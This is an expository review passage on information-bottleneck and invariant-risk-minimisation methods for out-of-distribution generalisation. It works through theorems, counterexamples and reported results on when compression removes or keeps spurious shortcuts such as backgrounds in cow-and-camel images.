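Dubois and colleagues define a representation as minimal relative to a family of classifiers if no classifier in that family can use it to tell apart examples with the same label. They call their training method the decodable information bottleneck.

To train for this, they attach several classifiers, called heads, to one encoder. One head predicts the real label. Three or four others receive arbitrary labels that split each class at random: these cows are group A, those cows are group B. Each extra head learns to predict its arbitrary labels, but the gradient it sends back to the encoder has its sign reversed, so the encoder learns to make the task impossible. (Adversarial methods for removing domain information use the same trick with heads that predict the domain.)

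Dubois and colleagues tested the result harshly. After freezing the encoder, they looked for a classifier that fits the training data and does as badly as possible on the test data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the worst classifier they found had these log losses:

| Training method for the encoder | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| no regularisation | 10.23 | 4.62 |
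| dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| VIB | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| decodable bottleneck | 1.41 | 1.38 |

This set-up was designed to match the theory. In standard classification, the method did slightly worse than dropout. Across 562 convolutional networks, the amount of within-class information that the later layers could use had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the gap between training and test accuracy.

They also overlaid handwritten digits on the photographs as distractors. The more weight they gave to minimality, the harder it became to read the digit from the representation. This confirms that the method can remove a visible pattern that doesn't help predict the label. It gives little evidence about grass, which does help predict the label in training.

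### A separate code for nuisances

Compression can also go wrong by keeping too little. An encoder that has found one easy signal has little reason to keep others that duplicate it, and the easy signal may be the one that disappears in new data. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, want Z to contain every signal in the input that is correlated with the label. They add a second code, Zₙ, for the nuisances, and four losses determine what goes where:

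- The VIB loss makes Z predict the label and limits its information about the input.
- A reconstruction loss requires Z and Zₙ together to reproduce the picture.
- A small classifier learns to predict the label from Zₙ, and the encoder learns to keep that classifier's output uniform.
- A discriminator learns to tell the pair (Z, Zₙ) from independent Gaussian noise, and the encoder learns to prevent it, which pushes the two codes towards independence.

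The codes must together describe the whole picture, and Zₙ must not reveal the label, so signals related to the label, including the grass, have to go into Z. The method treats something as a nuisance only if it is unrelated to the label in training, so it is meant to stop grass from being the *only* thing in Z, not to remove it.

The lemma behind the method needs one more condition than Jeong and colleagues state. They claim that Z keeps all the label information if Z and Zₙ together determine the input, the two codes are independent of each other, and Zₙ is independent of the label. But suppose the input is two random bits and the label records whether they differ. If Z holds one bit and Zₙ holds the other, all three conditions are met, yet Z alone gives no information about the label. The lemma holds if the two codes must also be independent given the label. The flaw probably matters little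 in practice, because the VIB loss trains Z to predict the label.

Jeong and colleagues' method reduced the error on CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe artificial corruption (noise, fog and so on) from 26.5% with ordinary training to 19.5%. VIB alone reached only 24.9%, and on the 100-class version of the test it was slightly worse than ordinary training on average. Jeong and colleagues' method also reduced the error on clean pictures, from 6.1% to 5.0%, so part of the gain comes from a generally better classifier. On ImageNet photographs with backgrounds swapped for ones from random other classes, the method raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 77.8% to 80.5%. The gap between this accuracy and the accuracy with backgrounds from the same class shrank only from 8.5 to 7.8 points.

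### Compression or failed optimisation?

When a bottleneck method performs badly, either the compression has removed something useful or the training has failed to find a good solution. Tavakoli and Bose provide data that help distinguish these causes. They trained a convolutional network with plain cross-entropy, froze it, and then trained a new small compressor and decoder on its ten class probabilities for each value of λ. They compared these with VIBs trained end to end, one for each λ.

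The design follows from a proof that, for inputs with finitely many values, a frozen representation can serve every λ without loss if and only if it is sufficient. The true posterior is a minimal sufficient representation, so class probabilities are a natural choice. A well-trained ordinary classifier therefore approximates a minimal sufficient representation in its output layer, even without a penalty on information.

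The four datasets were MNIST and SVHN (digits) and CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (objects), with 5,000 training images from each and eight values of λ between 0.005 and 0.5. Average accuracy across all datasets and values of λ was 65.6% for the separated method, 57.3% for the end-to-end VIBs, and 60.9% for a single VIB that receives λ as an input. The separated method led the end-to-end VIBs by only 1.6 points at the weakest compression. At the strongest, the end-to-end VIB for CIFAR-10 had fallen to 10.3%, about the level of guessing, while the separated model was at 29.1%.

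That looks like a failure of optimisation, but accuracy is not what these models minimise. Adding λ times the measured rate (the KL penalty) to the test cross-entropy gives the quantity that they do minimise. At λ = 0.259, the second-strongest compression, the figures that Tavakoli and Bose report work out as follows:

| Dataset | Accuracy, end-to-end | Accuracy, separated | Loss, end-to-end | Loss, separated |
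|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.3% | 86.8% | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| SVHN | 27.2% | 62.9% | 2.15 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.7% | 46.2% | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| STL-10 | 29.5% | 44.3% | 2.00 | 2.11 |

On three of the four datasets, the end-to-end VIB has the lower loss, even though its accuracy is 15 to 20 points worse on two of them. Optimisation succeeded on those three datasets, and the objective caused the low accuracy. On SVHN, the end-to-end loss is clearly higher, so training probably missed a better solution. At λ = 0.5, the two losses agree to within 0.01 on every dataset, including CIFAR-10, where the collapsed VIB has a loss of 2.304 and the separated model has a loss of 2.300.

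Some of the collapse seems to be due to chance in training. When Tavakoli and Bose trained on all four datasets together, the accuracy of the end-to-end VIB at λ = 0.259 varied widely between random seeds. Above about 3 nats, the end-to-end VIBs trained on single datasets had lower cross-entropy than the separated method at the same measured rate, so the separated method is not better at compression in general. The measured rates are only upper bounds on I(X;Z), and they may be looser for one method than for the other, so small differences in loss mean little.

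A poor score under strong compression is weak evidence that minimal representations predict badly. At the chosen λ, a useful model and a useless one may have nearly the same loss, or training may have got stuck. Comparing losses as well as accuracies would often show which happened, but readers can't do this when a paper reports only accuracy.

### What compression guarantees on the training distribution

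The usual argument for compression is that a simpler representation leaves less room for overfitting. Shwartz-Ziv and others proposed an influential conjecture that, with n training examples, the gap between test and training error would be at most about √(2^I(X;Z) / 2n), so each bit removed would halve the number of examples needed.

Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, confirmed part of the idea and refuted the rest. They proved that, for a representation fixed in advance, the number of examples needed has a bound that grows exponentially with the representation's entropy. But the bound also grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks, and they showed that this can't be avoided. Some problems with only 2 bits of entropy require as many as 2^100 examples for an error of 1%.

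The guarantee does not hold for a learned encoder. In their counterexample, the encoder stores the training set as a lookup table. It outputs the stored label for a training photograph and "cow" for any other photograph. Z is a single bit, so I(X;Z) is at most 1 bit, and the training error is zero. On the training set, Z is indistinguishable from a perfect minimal sufficient representation, yet the encoder misclassifies every new photograph of a camel as a cow.

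Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, found a bound that survives this example. For a fixed encoder they prove that the gap is at most of order

√((I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n),

which replaces the exponential with a linear term and counts only superfluous information. This case covers features pre-trained on separate data. For an encoder learned from the training set S, they add a term inside the square root, I(encoder;S), which measures how much the encoder depends on the particular examples it was trained on. The lookup table contains n labels, so with balanced classes its I(encoder;S) is about n bits. Dividing by n leaves a constant, and the bound promises nothing, as it should. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe compression as one way to control the gap and not a necessary one.

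The new term, which accounts for the encoder's dependence on the training inputs, is hard to estimate for a large network. The information that the representations of those inputs carry about them is at most the amount for a fixed encoder plus this term. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show that the term can't exceed the average number of bits needed to write down the network's parameters.

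They estimate that length without writing the parameters down, using prequential regret. They divide the training set into blocks, train on the blocks seen so far, and record the log loss on the next block before adding it. The regret is the total of these losses minus the final model's log loss on the whole training set. A lookup table that guesses on unseen pictures has a regret of about one bit per example, while a network that quickly learns a general rule has a much smaller regret. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between regret and the generalisation gap.

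These bounds all compare the error on the training set with the error on fresh data from the same distribution, so none of them covers a new domain. A classifier that uses only the background easily satisfies them, because its representation has just 0.47 superfluous bits, its rule is short, and its regret is low when grass predicts the animal in the next block of pictures from the same pastures. Its error is about 10% on both the training pictures and new ones from the same distribution, so there is hardly any gap between them. But its error is 50% in a country where the background is unrelated to the animal.

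Tavakoli and Bose come closest to a guarantee that holds in new domains. They show that the label information a representation loses, I(X;Y|Z), grows by at most a factor of k if every input keeps its label probabilities and no input becomes more than k times as common. This bound limits what a newly trained compressor and decoder could miss, but not the error of the old classifier. It also doesn't apply to the foggy photographs, because their label probabilities change in the new country. In that example, the minimal sufficient representation loses no label information in the original country but loses 0.27 of the 0.53 available bits in the new one.

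## When compression selects stable features

No method can guarantee low error in every conceivable domain, because one of those domains could reverse all the labels. Any guarantee must therefore assume that something stays the same across domains. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) assume that the rule connecting the invariant features to the label is the same everywhere, and let nearly everything else change. For linear models, they prove when compression removes a shortcut and when it doesn't.

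The paper's simplest example has two bits. The invariant bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and always matches the label. The spurious bit agrees with the invariant bit with probability p. At p = 0.9, this is the same problem as the clear cow photographs, with the outline as the invariant bit and the background as the spurious bit. Keeping both takes 1.469 bits and keeping only the invariant bit takes 1 bit, and either choice allows perfect predictions. Keeping only the spurious bit also takes 1 bit, but 10% of predictions are then wrong.

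The error-free representation that keeps the least information drops the shortcut. This requires some pictures in which the two bits disagree, but not domain labels or more than one domain. Dropping the shortcut saves the entropy of that disagreement, which is 0.469 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.081 bits at p = 0.99. At p = 1 the bits are identical, so dropping one saves nothing, and the training data don't show which one the label follows.

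### Why zero error is not enough

A linear classifier on these two bits computes the score a × (invariant bit) + b × (spurious bit) and predicts 1 if the score is above (a + b)/2. It gets all four combinations right whenever a is larger than |b|. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the possible scores are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the cut-off is 0.75. This classifier and one with b = 0 both make no errors in any training environment, so ERM can return either, and adding more environments of the same kind doesn't change this.

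The classifier with b = 0.5 would work even in a country where most cows stand on sand, because it classifies cows on sand correctly. It fails when the spurious feature takes a value that never occurred in training. Suppose this feature measures how green the background is, and backgrounds in a new country have a value of 5. A camel there scores 2.5, so the classifier labels it a cow.

Entropy distinguishes the two classifiers. With b = 0.5 the score takes four values and has an entropy of 1.469 bits, while with b = 0 it takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit. The penalty has to apply to the score, as it does in Ahuja and colleagues' main theorems, because both classifiers output the same single bit after the cut-off.

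### When the shortcut predicts better

The invariant bit in this example is *fully informative*, meaning that once it is known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. The invariant features are therefore a sufficient representation in every domain. This remains true when the labels contain random errors unrelated to the features. Ahuja and colleagues think that most datasets with human labels are of this type, because annotators look at the object and not at its surroundings. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) likewise treats perfectly informative core features as one of the most standard cases in research on shortcuts.

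Invariant features are *partially informative* if the shortcut contains information about the label that they lack. For example, an annotator who can't make out a blurred animal may guess from the background, so the background helps predict the label. The foggy photographs are another example.

Compression alone can then choose the shortcut, as Ahuja and colleagues show with an example based on XOR, the operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ. The label is the XOR of two invariant bits, except that random errors flip a fraction q of the labels. The spurious bit copies the label after these errors, and makes mistakes of its own at a rate c that varies between environments. Suppose q is 25%, and c is 10% in one training environment and 20% in another:

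| What Z keeps | Cost | Average training error | Error in a new domain with c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| both invariant bits | 2 bits | 25% | 25% |
| spurious bit | 1 bit | 15% | 90% |

The shortcut needs fewer bits and predicts better in training, so compression favours it. An encoder that computes the XOR itself could reduce the invariant route to 1 bit, but the shortcut would still have the lower training error.

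### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, rejects this shortcut by seeking a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) formally states the objective as minimising the total training loss over predictors that meet this condition. In the XOR example, no single classifier that uses the spurious bit is optimal in both environments, because it should be 90% confident in one and 80% confident in the other. A classifier that uses the two invariant bits should be 75% confident everywhere.

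Searching for the best classifier inside a search for the best representation is difficult. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor w, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to w. A non-zero slope means scaling the predictions up or down would lower the loss in that environment.

The regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, shows what the penalty adds to ERM. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ alone differs slightly between the two environments, and fitting the pooled data gives a compromise of 0.968. At that value, the slopes of the loss in the two environments are +0.62 and −0.62. They cancel in the pooled loss, so ERM leaves the coefficient unchanged, but their squares add up to a penalty of 0.78. Predicting Y from X₁ with a coefficient of 1 gives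 a slope of zero in both environments, so the penalty is zero.

IRM depends on the shortcut behaving differently in different training environments, so *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, varies the strength of the shortcuts between training sets.

In some problems, neither invariance nor compression is enough alone. Suppose the label is a noisy copy of an invariant bit. One spurious bit is another noisy copy of the invariant bit, and a second is a noisy copy of the label whose error rate varies between environments. IRM excludes the copy of the label but allows the copy of the invariant bit, which adds nothing to the prediction and so doesn't disturb the invariance. Compression removes this remaining spurious bit because encoding it takes extra bits.

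Ahuja and colleagues combine the two principles in IB-IRM. It selects the predictor whose output has the lowest entropy among those that satisfy the IRM condition and have an average training error below a threshold. IB-ERM is the same method without the IRM condition.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems for classification assume that each input is a linear mixture of invariant features U and spurious features V, and that both can be recovered from the input. The label depends on which side of a hyperplane U lies on, but random errors flip a fraction q of the labels, where q is below one half. The hyperplane and q are the same in every environment. No classifier can guarantee a worst-case error below q, so a method succeeds if its error is q in every environment.

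**New values of the invariant features make a guarantee impossible.** Suppose the training values of U are bounded and there is a gap between the two classes. By Theorem 2, every deterministic algorithm then has an error above q in some environment. The proof tilts the hyperplane. For example, if every training point has a margin of at least 1 and a length of at most 10, adding a vector of length 0.05 to the hyperplane's normal vector changes each margin by at most 0.5, so no training point switches sides. Infinitely many hyperplanes could therefore have produced the same data, but an algorithm can output only one. A new environment can put all its inputs where that hyperplane and the true one give different labels.

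For linear regression, by contrast, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM succeeds with more than 2d training environments in general position, where d is the number of input dimensions, even if the features take any new values. Regression data determine a slope that still applies at new values, whereas hyperplanes with slightly different tilts can separate the same classification data.

In *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Deng and Jia (2022) argue that requiring the invariant features to keep their training values is too strong a condition, and that the optimal solution can be reached without it. By Theorem 2, any result that drops this condition must restrict the problem in some other way. Deng and Jia also describe two failure modes of IB-IRM.

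**ERM and IRM fail when the shortcut takes new values.** Theorem 3 also assumes that U takes only values seen in training and that the training values of V are bounded. If every combination of U and V in a new environment also occurs in training, ERM and IRM both succeed, even if they use the shortcut. If V can take new values, both fail for the same reason as in the two-bit example. A small enough weight on V changes no training prediction, so the classifier remains optimal in every training environment and satisfies the IRM condition. A large enough new value of V then flips its predictions.

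Here, "fail" means that the objective's optimal solutions include bad classifiers. Gradient descent may still find a good one.

If the invariant features keep their training values, the results for linear classification are as follows:

| Invariant features | Shortcut can take new values | Methods with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| fully informative | no | ERM, IRM, IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
| fully informative | yes | IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
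| partially informative | no | IRM, IB-IRM |
| partially informative | yes | IB-IRM |

The last row rests on a narrower theorem than the others. It covers binary features and encoders that can only select or discard them, and it requires the invariant features to have the same distribution in every environment. The training data must also include at least two environments in which the shortcut copies the label with different error rates.

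**Compression removes a fully informative problem's shortcuts.** The first part of Theorem 4 assumes that V = AU + W in training, where A is a fixed matrix and W is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of U. The proof has four steps:

1. Write the classifier's score as a·U + b·V. Substituting for V gives (a + bA)·U + b·W.
2. The classifier is on the correct side for every training value of the noise, including values that push it towards the wrong side. It therefore stays on the correct side without the noise term b·W.
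3. Adding independent noise strictly increases entropy. Removing b·W thus gives the same error at a lower entropy, so the lowest-entropy solution must have b = 0.
4. That solution depends only on U and is right for all training values of U, which are the only values that can occur in a new environment.

The argument works for discrete features, provided that the noise in different shortcuts can't cancel out, but it has a gap for continuous features. Differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables, falls whenever scores shrink, so Ahuja and colleagues impose a minimum size on the weights. Step 3 leaves out this minimum. Suppose the shortcut is an invariant feature u plus a little noise W. Weights of 0.8 and −0.6 give the score 0.8u − 0.6(u + W) = 0.2u − 0.6W. The weight vector still has length 1, but the shortcut has cancelled most of the score. If the noise is small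 enough, this score has lower entropy than u alone with a weight of 1. The lowest-entropy classifier can therefore use the shortcut to shrink its scores. This gap probably doesn't matter in practice, because Ahuja and colleagues' training loss has no minimum size for the weights.

The assumption about V also excludes the two-bit example, because the noise depends on the invariant bit when the relation is written as a sum. Counting the bits directly gives the answer for that example.

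The second part of Theorem 4 covers linear regression with partially informative features, where IRM and IB-IRM succeed but ERM and IB-ERM fail. Compression contributes nothing to this success. With more than 2d environments in general position, only the correct predictor and the one that always outputs zero satisfy the IRM condition, and the error threshold excludes the zero predictor. Adding the bottleneck therefore does no harm here, which is useful because people rarely know which type of problem they have.

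### From entropy to variance

Networks can't easily minimise the entropy of a continuous output, so Ahuja and colleagues derive a simpler loss:

1. They turn the constraints into penalties. Each environment contributes its average loss R^e, the squared slope from IRMv1, and the entropy of the model's output within that environment.
2. They replace the entropy within each environment with the entropy of the output on the pooled data, which is at least as large as the average of the separate entropies.
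3. They use the fact that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all continuous distributions with a given variance. For a single output, the entropy is therefore at most ½ ln(2πe·Var), and lowering the variance lowers this bound.

With Φ as the model's output, the final loss is

Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² + γ Var(Φ) ],

where the gradient is taken at w = 1. Setting λ = 0 gives IB-ERM, setting γ = 0 gives IRMv1, and setting both to zero gives ERM.

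Variance can be a poor proxy for entropy in classification. Suppose a classifier's outputs are close to +1 for cows and −1 for camels, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The differential entropy is −0.27 bits (it can be negative), but the Gaussian upper bound based on variance is 2.05 bits. Nearly all of the variance comes from the distance between the two classes, which the classifier needs to tell them apart. A strong variance penalty therefore reduces the classifier's confidence as well as removing excess information.

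### Faster unlearning of the shortcut

In the two-bit example, plain gradient descent eventually learns to ignore the shortcut, but very slowly. Theorem 5 shows that the variance penalty speeds this up.

Code the bits as −1 and +1, so that the score is a times the invariant bit plus b times the spurious bit. Let r = a + b, which is the margin on pictures where the bits agree, and let s = a − b, the margin where they disagree. With the exponential loss that the theorem uses, and both weights starting at zero, training follows two separate equations:

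dr/dt = 2p(e^(−r) − 2γr)

ds/dt = 2(1 − p)(e^(−s) − 2γs)

Without the penalty (γ = 0), the solutions are r = ln(1 + 2pt) and s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t). At p = 0.9, the margin r grows faster than s because nine pictures in ten contribute to it. The gap between the margins is twice the weight on the shortcut, and it grows towards ln 9, or about 2.2. The shortcut's share of the total weight shrinks only because the weight on the invariant bit keeps growing logarithmically.

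With the penalty, both margins settle at the same finite value r, which satisfies e^(−r) = 2γr. The weight on the shortcut then falls to zero exponentially fast.

For p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, Ahuja and colleagues report that |b/a| for ERM is still at least 0.09 by the time their bound guarantees that IB-ERM has reduced it to 0.001. Solving the equations directly shows that IB-ERM reaches 0.001 sooner than the bound guarantees, after about 17 units of training time, when ERM is still at 0.40. ERM would need around 10^477 units to reach 0.001.

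### The 2021 experiments

Ahuja and colleagues tested the methods on four image datasets, with these accuracies on the new domain:

| Dataset | Invariant features | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, ten digits | fully informative | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured MNIST, noisy binary labels | partially informative | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
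| Terra Incognita | assumed fully informative | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO on coloured backgrounds | assumed fully informative | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

In the first dataset, each handwritten digit has its own colour. In one training environment, every image has the matching colour. In the other, 90% do and the rest are coloured at random. In the test environment, all colours are random. Adding the bottleneck to ERM (IB-ERM) raised accuracy by 11.5 points, as the theory predicts, while IRM added almost nothing. However, a model trained on data with no link between colour and digit reached 99.0%, so IB-ERM closed only about 30% of the gap, not all of it as the two-bit logic would suggest.

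The task in the second dataset is to predict whether a digit is below 5. Random errors flip 25% of the labels, and the colour fails to match the resulting label 20% and 10% of the time in the two training environments but 90% of the time in the test. The rise from 16.8% to 50.2% only brings IB-ERM to the level of guessing, which is 50% on this task. IB-ERM no longer follows the colour, but this result doesn't show that it has learned the digits. IB-IRM's lead over IRM is smaller than the variation between runs.

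These figures also depend on choosing the penalty weights with labelled data from the test environment. When Ahuja and colleagues chose the weights with training-domain data instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. They acknowledge that this limits all current approaches on the dataset. The ten-digit results don't have this problem, since both ways of choosing the weights gave nearly the same accuracies.

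Terra Incognita consists of pictures from the wildlife cameras that Beery and colleagues studied. IB-ERM gained 6.6 points over ERM on it, but the test covered one camera location and three training runs, and ERM's standard deviation was 4.4 points. The COCO dataset shows objects from ten classes on plain backgrounds. In training, the background is the class's own colour 80% of the time, and the test uses colours absent from training. IB-ERM gained 9 points here, well above the variation between its four runs, but its accuracy was only 31.7%.

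*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* supplies simpler checks. Its Example 2 is the numerical version of the cow and camel problem. The error rates were:

| Training environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

IB-ERM almost solves the problem in both cases. IB-IRM solves it with three environments but does hardly better than guessing with six. IRM's condition excludes none of the error-free classifiers, so the failure must come from the practical loss, the training or the choice of penalty weights. IB-IRM has two weights to choose, and the search covered only 20 settings, using data in which the shortcut still works.

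The two penalties may also conflict. On separable data, increasing the scores always lowers the cross-entropy, so the slope that IRMv1 penalises is not zero at the right answer. Its size is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 5. Beyond a margin of about 1.3, larger scores reduce the IRMv1 penalty but increase the variance penalty. This conflict doesn't explain why three environments were enough.

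On Example 3, a partially informative problem, the order reversed. With six environments, IRM had an error of 0.14, compared with 0.19 for IB-IRM, 0.26 for IB-ERM and 0.33 for ERM. The standard deviations were nearly 0.2. With three environments, every method performed close to guessing level. IB-IRM has the widest guarantee, but a simpler method often beat it in these tests.

### The Invariant Information Bottleneck

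Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, combined the same two principles at about the same time. Their method, IIB, maximises

I(Z;Y) − λ I(Y;D|Z) − β I(X;Z).

The middle term measures how much the domain helps predict the label once Z is known. It is zero if the label has the same probabilities given Z in every domain. The domain-specific information I(Z;D|Y) instead measures how much Z reveals about the domain once the label is known. To estimate the middle term, Li and colleagues train one classifier that sees only Z and another that sees both Z and the domain, then subtract the second loss from the first. For I(X;Z), they use the KL penalty from the variational information bottleneck. IIB therefore doesn't rely on the slope with respect to a single factor, and it works with nonlinear classifiers.

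Like IRM, the middle term, I(Y;D|Z), does not penalise a shortcut when Z determines the label. The term is then zero whatever else Z contains, so only compression can remove the shortcut from a fully informative problem.

Li and colleagues emphasise two situations in which IRM keeps shortcuts. The first occurs when there are fewer training environments than spurious features, because some combination of those features can then look invariant in every environment. The second, a geometric skew, arises because training tends to find classifiers with small weights. A classifier that uses the shortcut for most pictures needs only small additional weights to correct the rest, whereas one that relies on the invariant features for every picture needs larger weights. In both situations the shortcut adds to I(X;Z), so Li and colleagues expect the compression term to remove it.

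The test of geometric skew used CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured lines added. Each class had its own pattern of lines, which appeared in half of its training pictures, and the test pictures had no lines. IIB had the highest accuracy, at 71.0%. Adding the bottleneck raised accuracy from 65.6% with ERM to 69.7% with IB-ERM, and from 42.7% with IRM to 65.8% with IB-IRM. The IRM penalty lowered accuracy both with and without the bottleneck.

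On the ten-digit coloured MNIST, Li and colleagues report accuracies of 74.2% for IIB, 71.8% for IB-IRM, 58.5% for IB-ERM and 11.2% for ERM. IIB's lead of 2.4 points over IB-IRM is smaller than the standard deviation of IIB's result, 4.8 points. Ahuja and colleagues describe the same dataset but got 71.8% with IB-ERM and 60.3% with ERM. The set-ups must have differed, so comparing results across the two papers isn't safe.

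The figures for IIB with one term removed are even less reliable. Li and colleagues report 69.5% without the invariance term and 66.9% without the compression term. They report identical test accuracies and standard deviations for the photographs with coloured lines, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error. Their results therefore can't show how much each term contributes.

The amount of compression strongly affects accuracy. On rotated digits, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduced the accuracy of IIB with a nonlinear classifier from 97.3% to 63.2%.

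Later work has used similar combinations. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) adds a penalty on I(Y;D|Z) to a system that sends compressed features to another device. The stated reason is that compression alone may favour a digit's colour, which has lower entropy than its shape. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) compares how well the confidence of several IRM variants matches their accuracy, and reports results that favour adding the bottleneck. *Coping with Change* (2023) applies invariance and minimality to images of closely related categories, and notes that most IRM studies use only datasets like MNIST.

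### Beyond linear models

Ahuja and colleagues assume in their proofs that the score is a linear function of the hidden features. They suggest extending the results to a nonlinear mixture by first recovering the hidden features and then applying the linear method, but recovery currently requires strong assumptions about how the features depend on one another. Li and colleagues also leave the nonlinear theory to future work.

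The two-bit example shows one obstacle. A nonlinear encoder can output 1 if the invariant feature plus half the spurious feature is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise. This rounding gives the output an entropy of 1 bit, the same as the invariant bit, so comparing entropies can't expose the shortcut. The encoder makes no errors in training, but it still labels a camel on a very green background as a cow.

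The invariance penalty can fail in nonlinear models. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the ideal invariant one on nearly all the training data and the ERM solution everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny, but it behaves like ERM on nearly all inputs from a new environment that is far enough from the training ones. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that the IRMv1 penalty can also allow a shortcut when the training environments are very similar and the shortcut gives a low enough loss.

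Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, offer a partial remedy that extends IRM but not the information bottleneck. They show that the IRMv1 penalty is a form of total variation (a measure of how much a function changes) that uses squared slopes. Replacing the squares with absolute values allows a wider range of losses and feature extractors.

Even when the structure is linear, knowing that a stable feature exists may not be enough to find it. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which one direction in the input has an invariant relation to the label. An exhaustive search can find this direction from a reasonable number of samples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can, assuming that a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard. They also measure how much the training environments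 differ, and show that under some shifts the number of samples needed is proportional to the inverse square of that difference.

This may be part of why IRM's results outside synthetic tests have been disappointing. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for handling shifts between data sources, includes IB-IRM among its invariance methods. It cites a case study in which IRM barely improved on ERM at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and notes that IRM's performance depends on sample size and on how common and strong the shortcuts are.

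## When compression keeps the shortcut

Compression removed the shortcut in the two-bit example because a tenth of the pictures showed an animal on the wrong background. Take those exceptions away, so that every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and the outline and the background each determine the label. An encoder that keeps only the outline has I(Z;Y) = 1 bit and I(X;Z) = 1 bit, and so does an encoder that keeps only the background. Both are minimal sufficient representations. (So is one that keeps both, because two bits that always agree have a joint entropy of 1 bit.)

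Minimality doesn't favour the encoder that keeps the outline over the one that keeps the background, because it depends only on the training distribution, where outline and background are the same variable. The encoders differ only on pictures that never occur in training, such as a cow on sand, where only the outline still gives the right answer. More training domains don't help if outline and background match in all of them, because each encoder then has a single classifier that is optimal in every domain, so both satisfy the IRM condition.

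*BoRAD* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, makes the general point that an information bottleneck can preserve a shortcut if the shortcut is the most compact sufficient statistic for the training distribution. In *Learning Robust Representations via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues justify keeping every label-related signal by imagining an adversary who may erase anything from future images as long as the label remains identifiable. If the adversary erased the background, an encoder that kept only background information could no longer predict the label.

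### Shortcuts that cost less than the real feature

Compression favours neither option in a tie, but Deng and Jia constructed two problems in which it favours the shortcut. Both use linear models, an invariant feature u whose sign determines the label, and a spurious feature v. The model computes a score a·u + b·v, and IB-IRM selects the lowest-entropy score among those that predict well and satisfy the IRM condition. In both problems, u is fully informative and takes no new values in the test environment. Ahuja and colleagues proved that IB-IRM succeeds under these conditions if the shortcut is a noisy function of the invariant features, so Deng and Jia changed how the shortcut arises.

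In their first problem, u is the shortcut plus noise. Leaving out random label errors, the values are:

| Environment | Shortcut v | Invariant feature u | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| training 1 | −2 | −3 or −1 | 0 |
| training 2 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| test | 1 | −1 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

The shortcut v is constant within each training environment, so its entropy there is zero. Any score that gives weight to u takes two values in each environment and has an entropy of 1 bit. IB-IRM therefore uses only v. In the test environment v is always 1, so the classifier always predicts 1 and is wrong half the time.

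This is an extreme case, since each training environment contains a single class, as if one camera photographed only camels and another only cows. But the result doesn't depend on measuring entropy within each environment. On the pooled data, the shortcut has 1 bit of entropy and u has 2, so compression still keeps the shortcut.

In the second problem, u is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4 in every environment, so its entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits. The shortcut copies the label, as +1 or −1 in one training environment and +0.5 or −0.5 in the other. Its entropy is 1 bit in each environment and 2 bits on the pooled data, still less than 2.585. IB-IRM again uses only the shortcut. In the test environment the shortcut has the opposite sign, so every prediction is wrong. Unlike the failure on the green camel in the earlier example, this one doesn't require the shortcut to take a new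 value, because +1 and −1 both occurred in training with the other label.

Deng and Jia's Theorem 2 generalises these cases. If a hyperplane in the shortcut features separates the classes across all training environments, and the shortcut has lower entropy than the invariant features in each environment, then ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail. As in Ahuja and colleagues' theorems, "fail" here means that the optimal solutions include bad ones.

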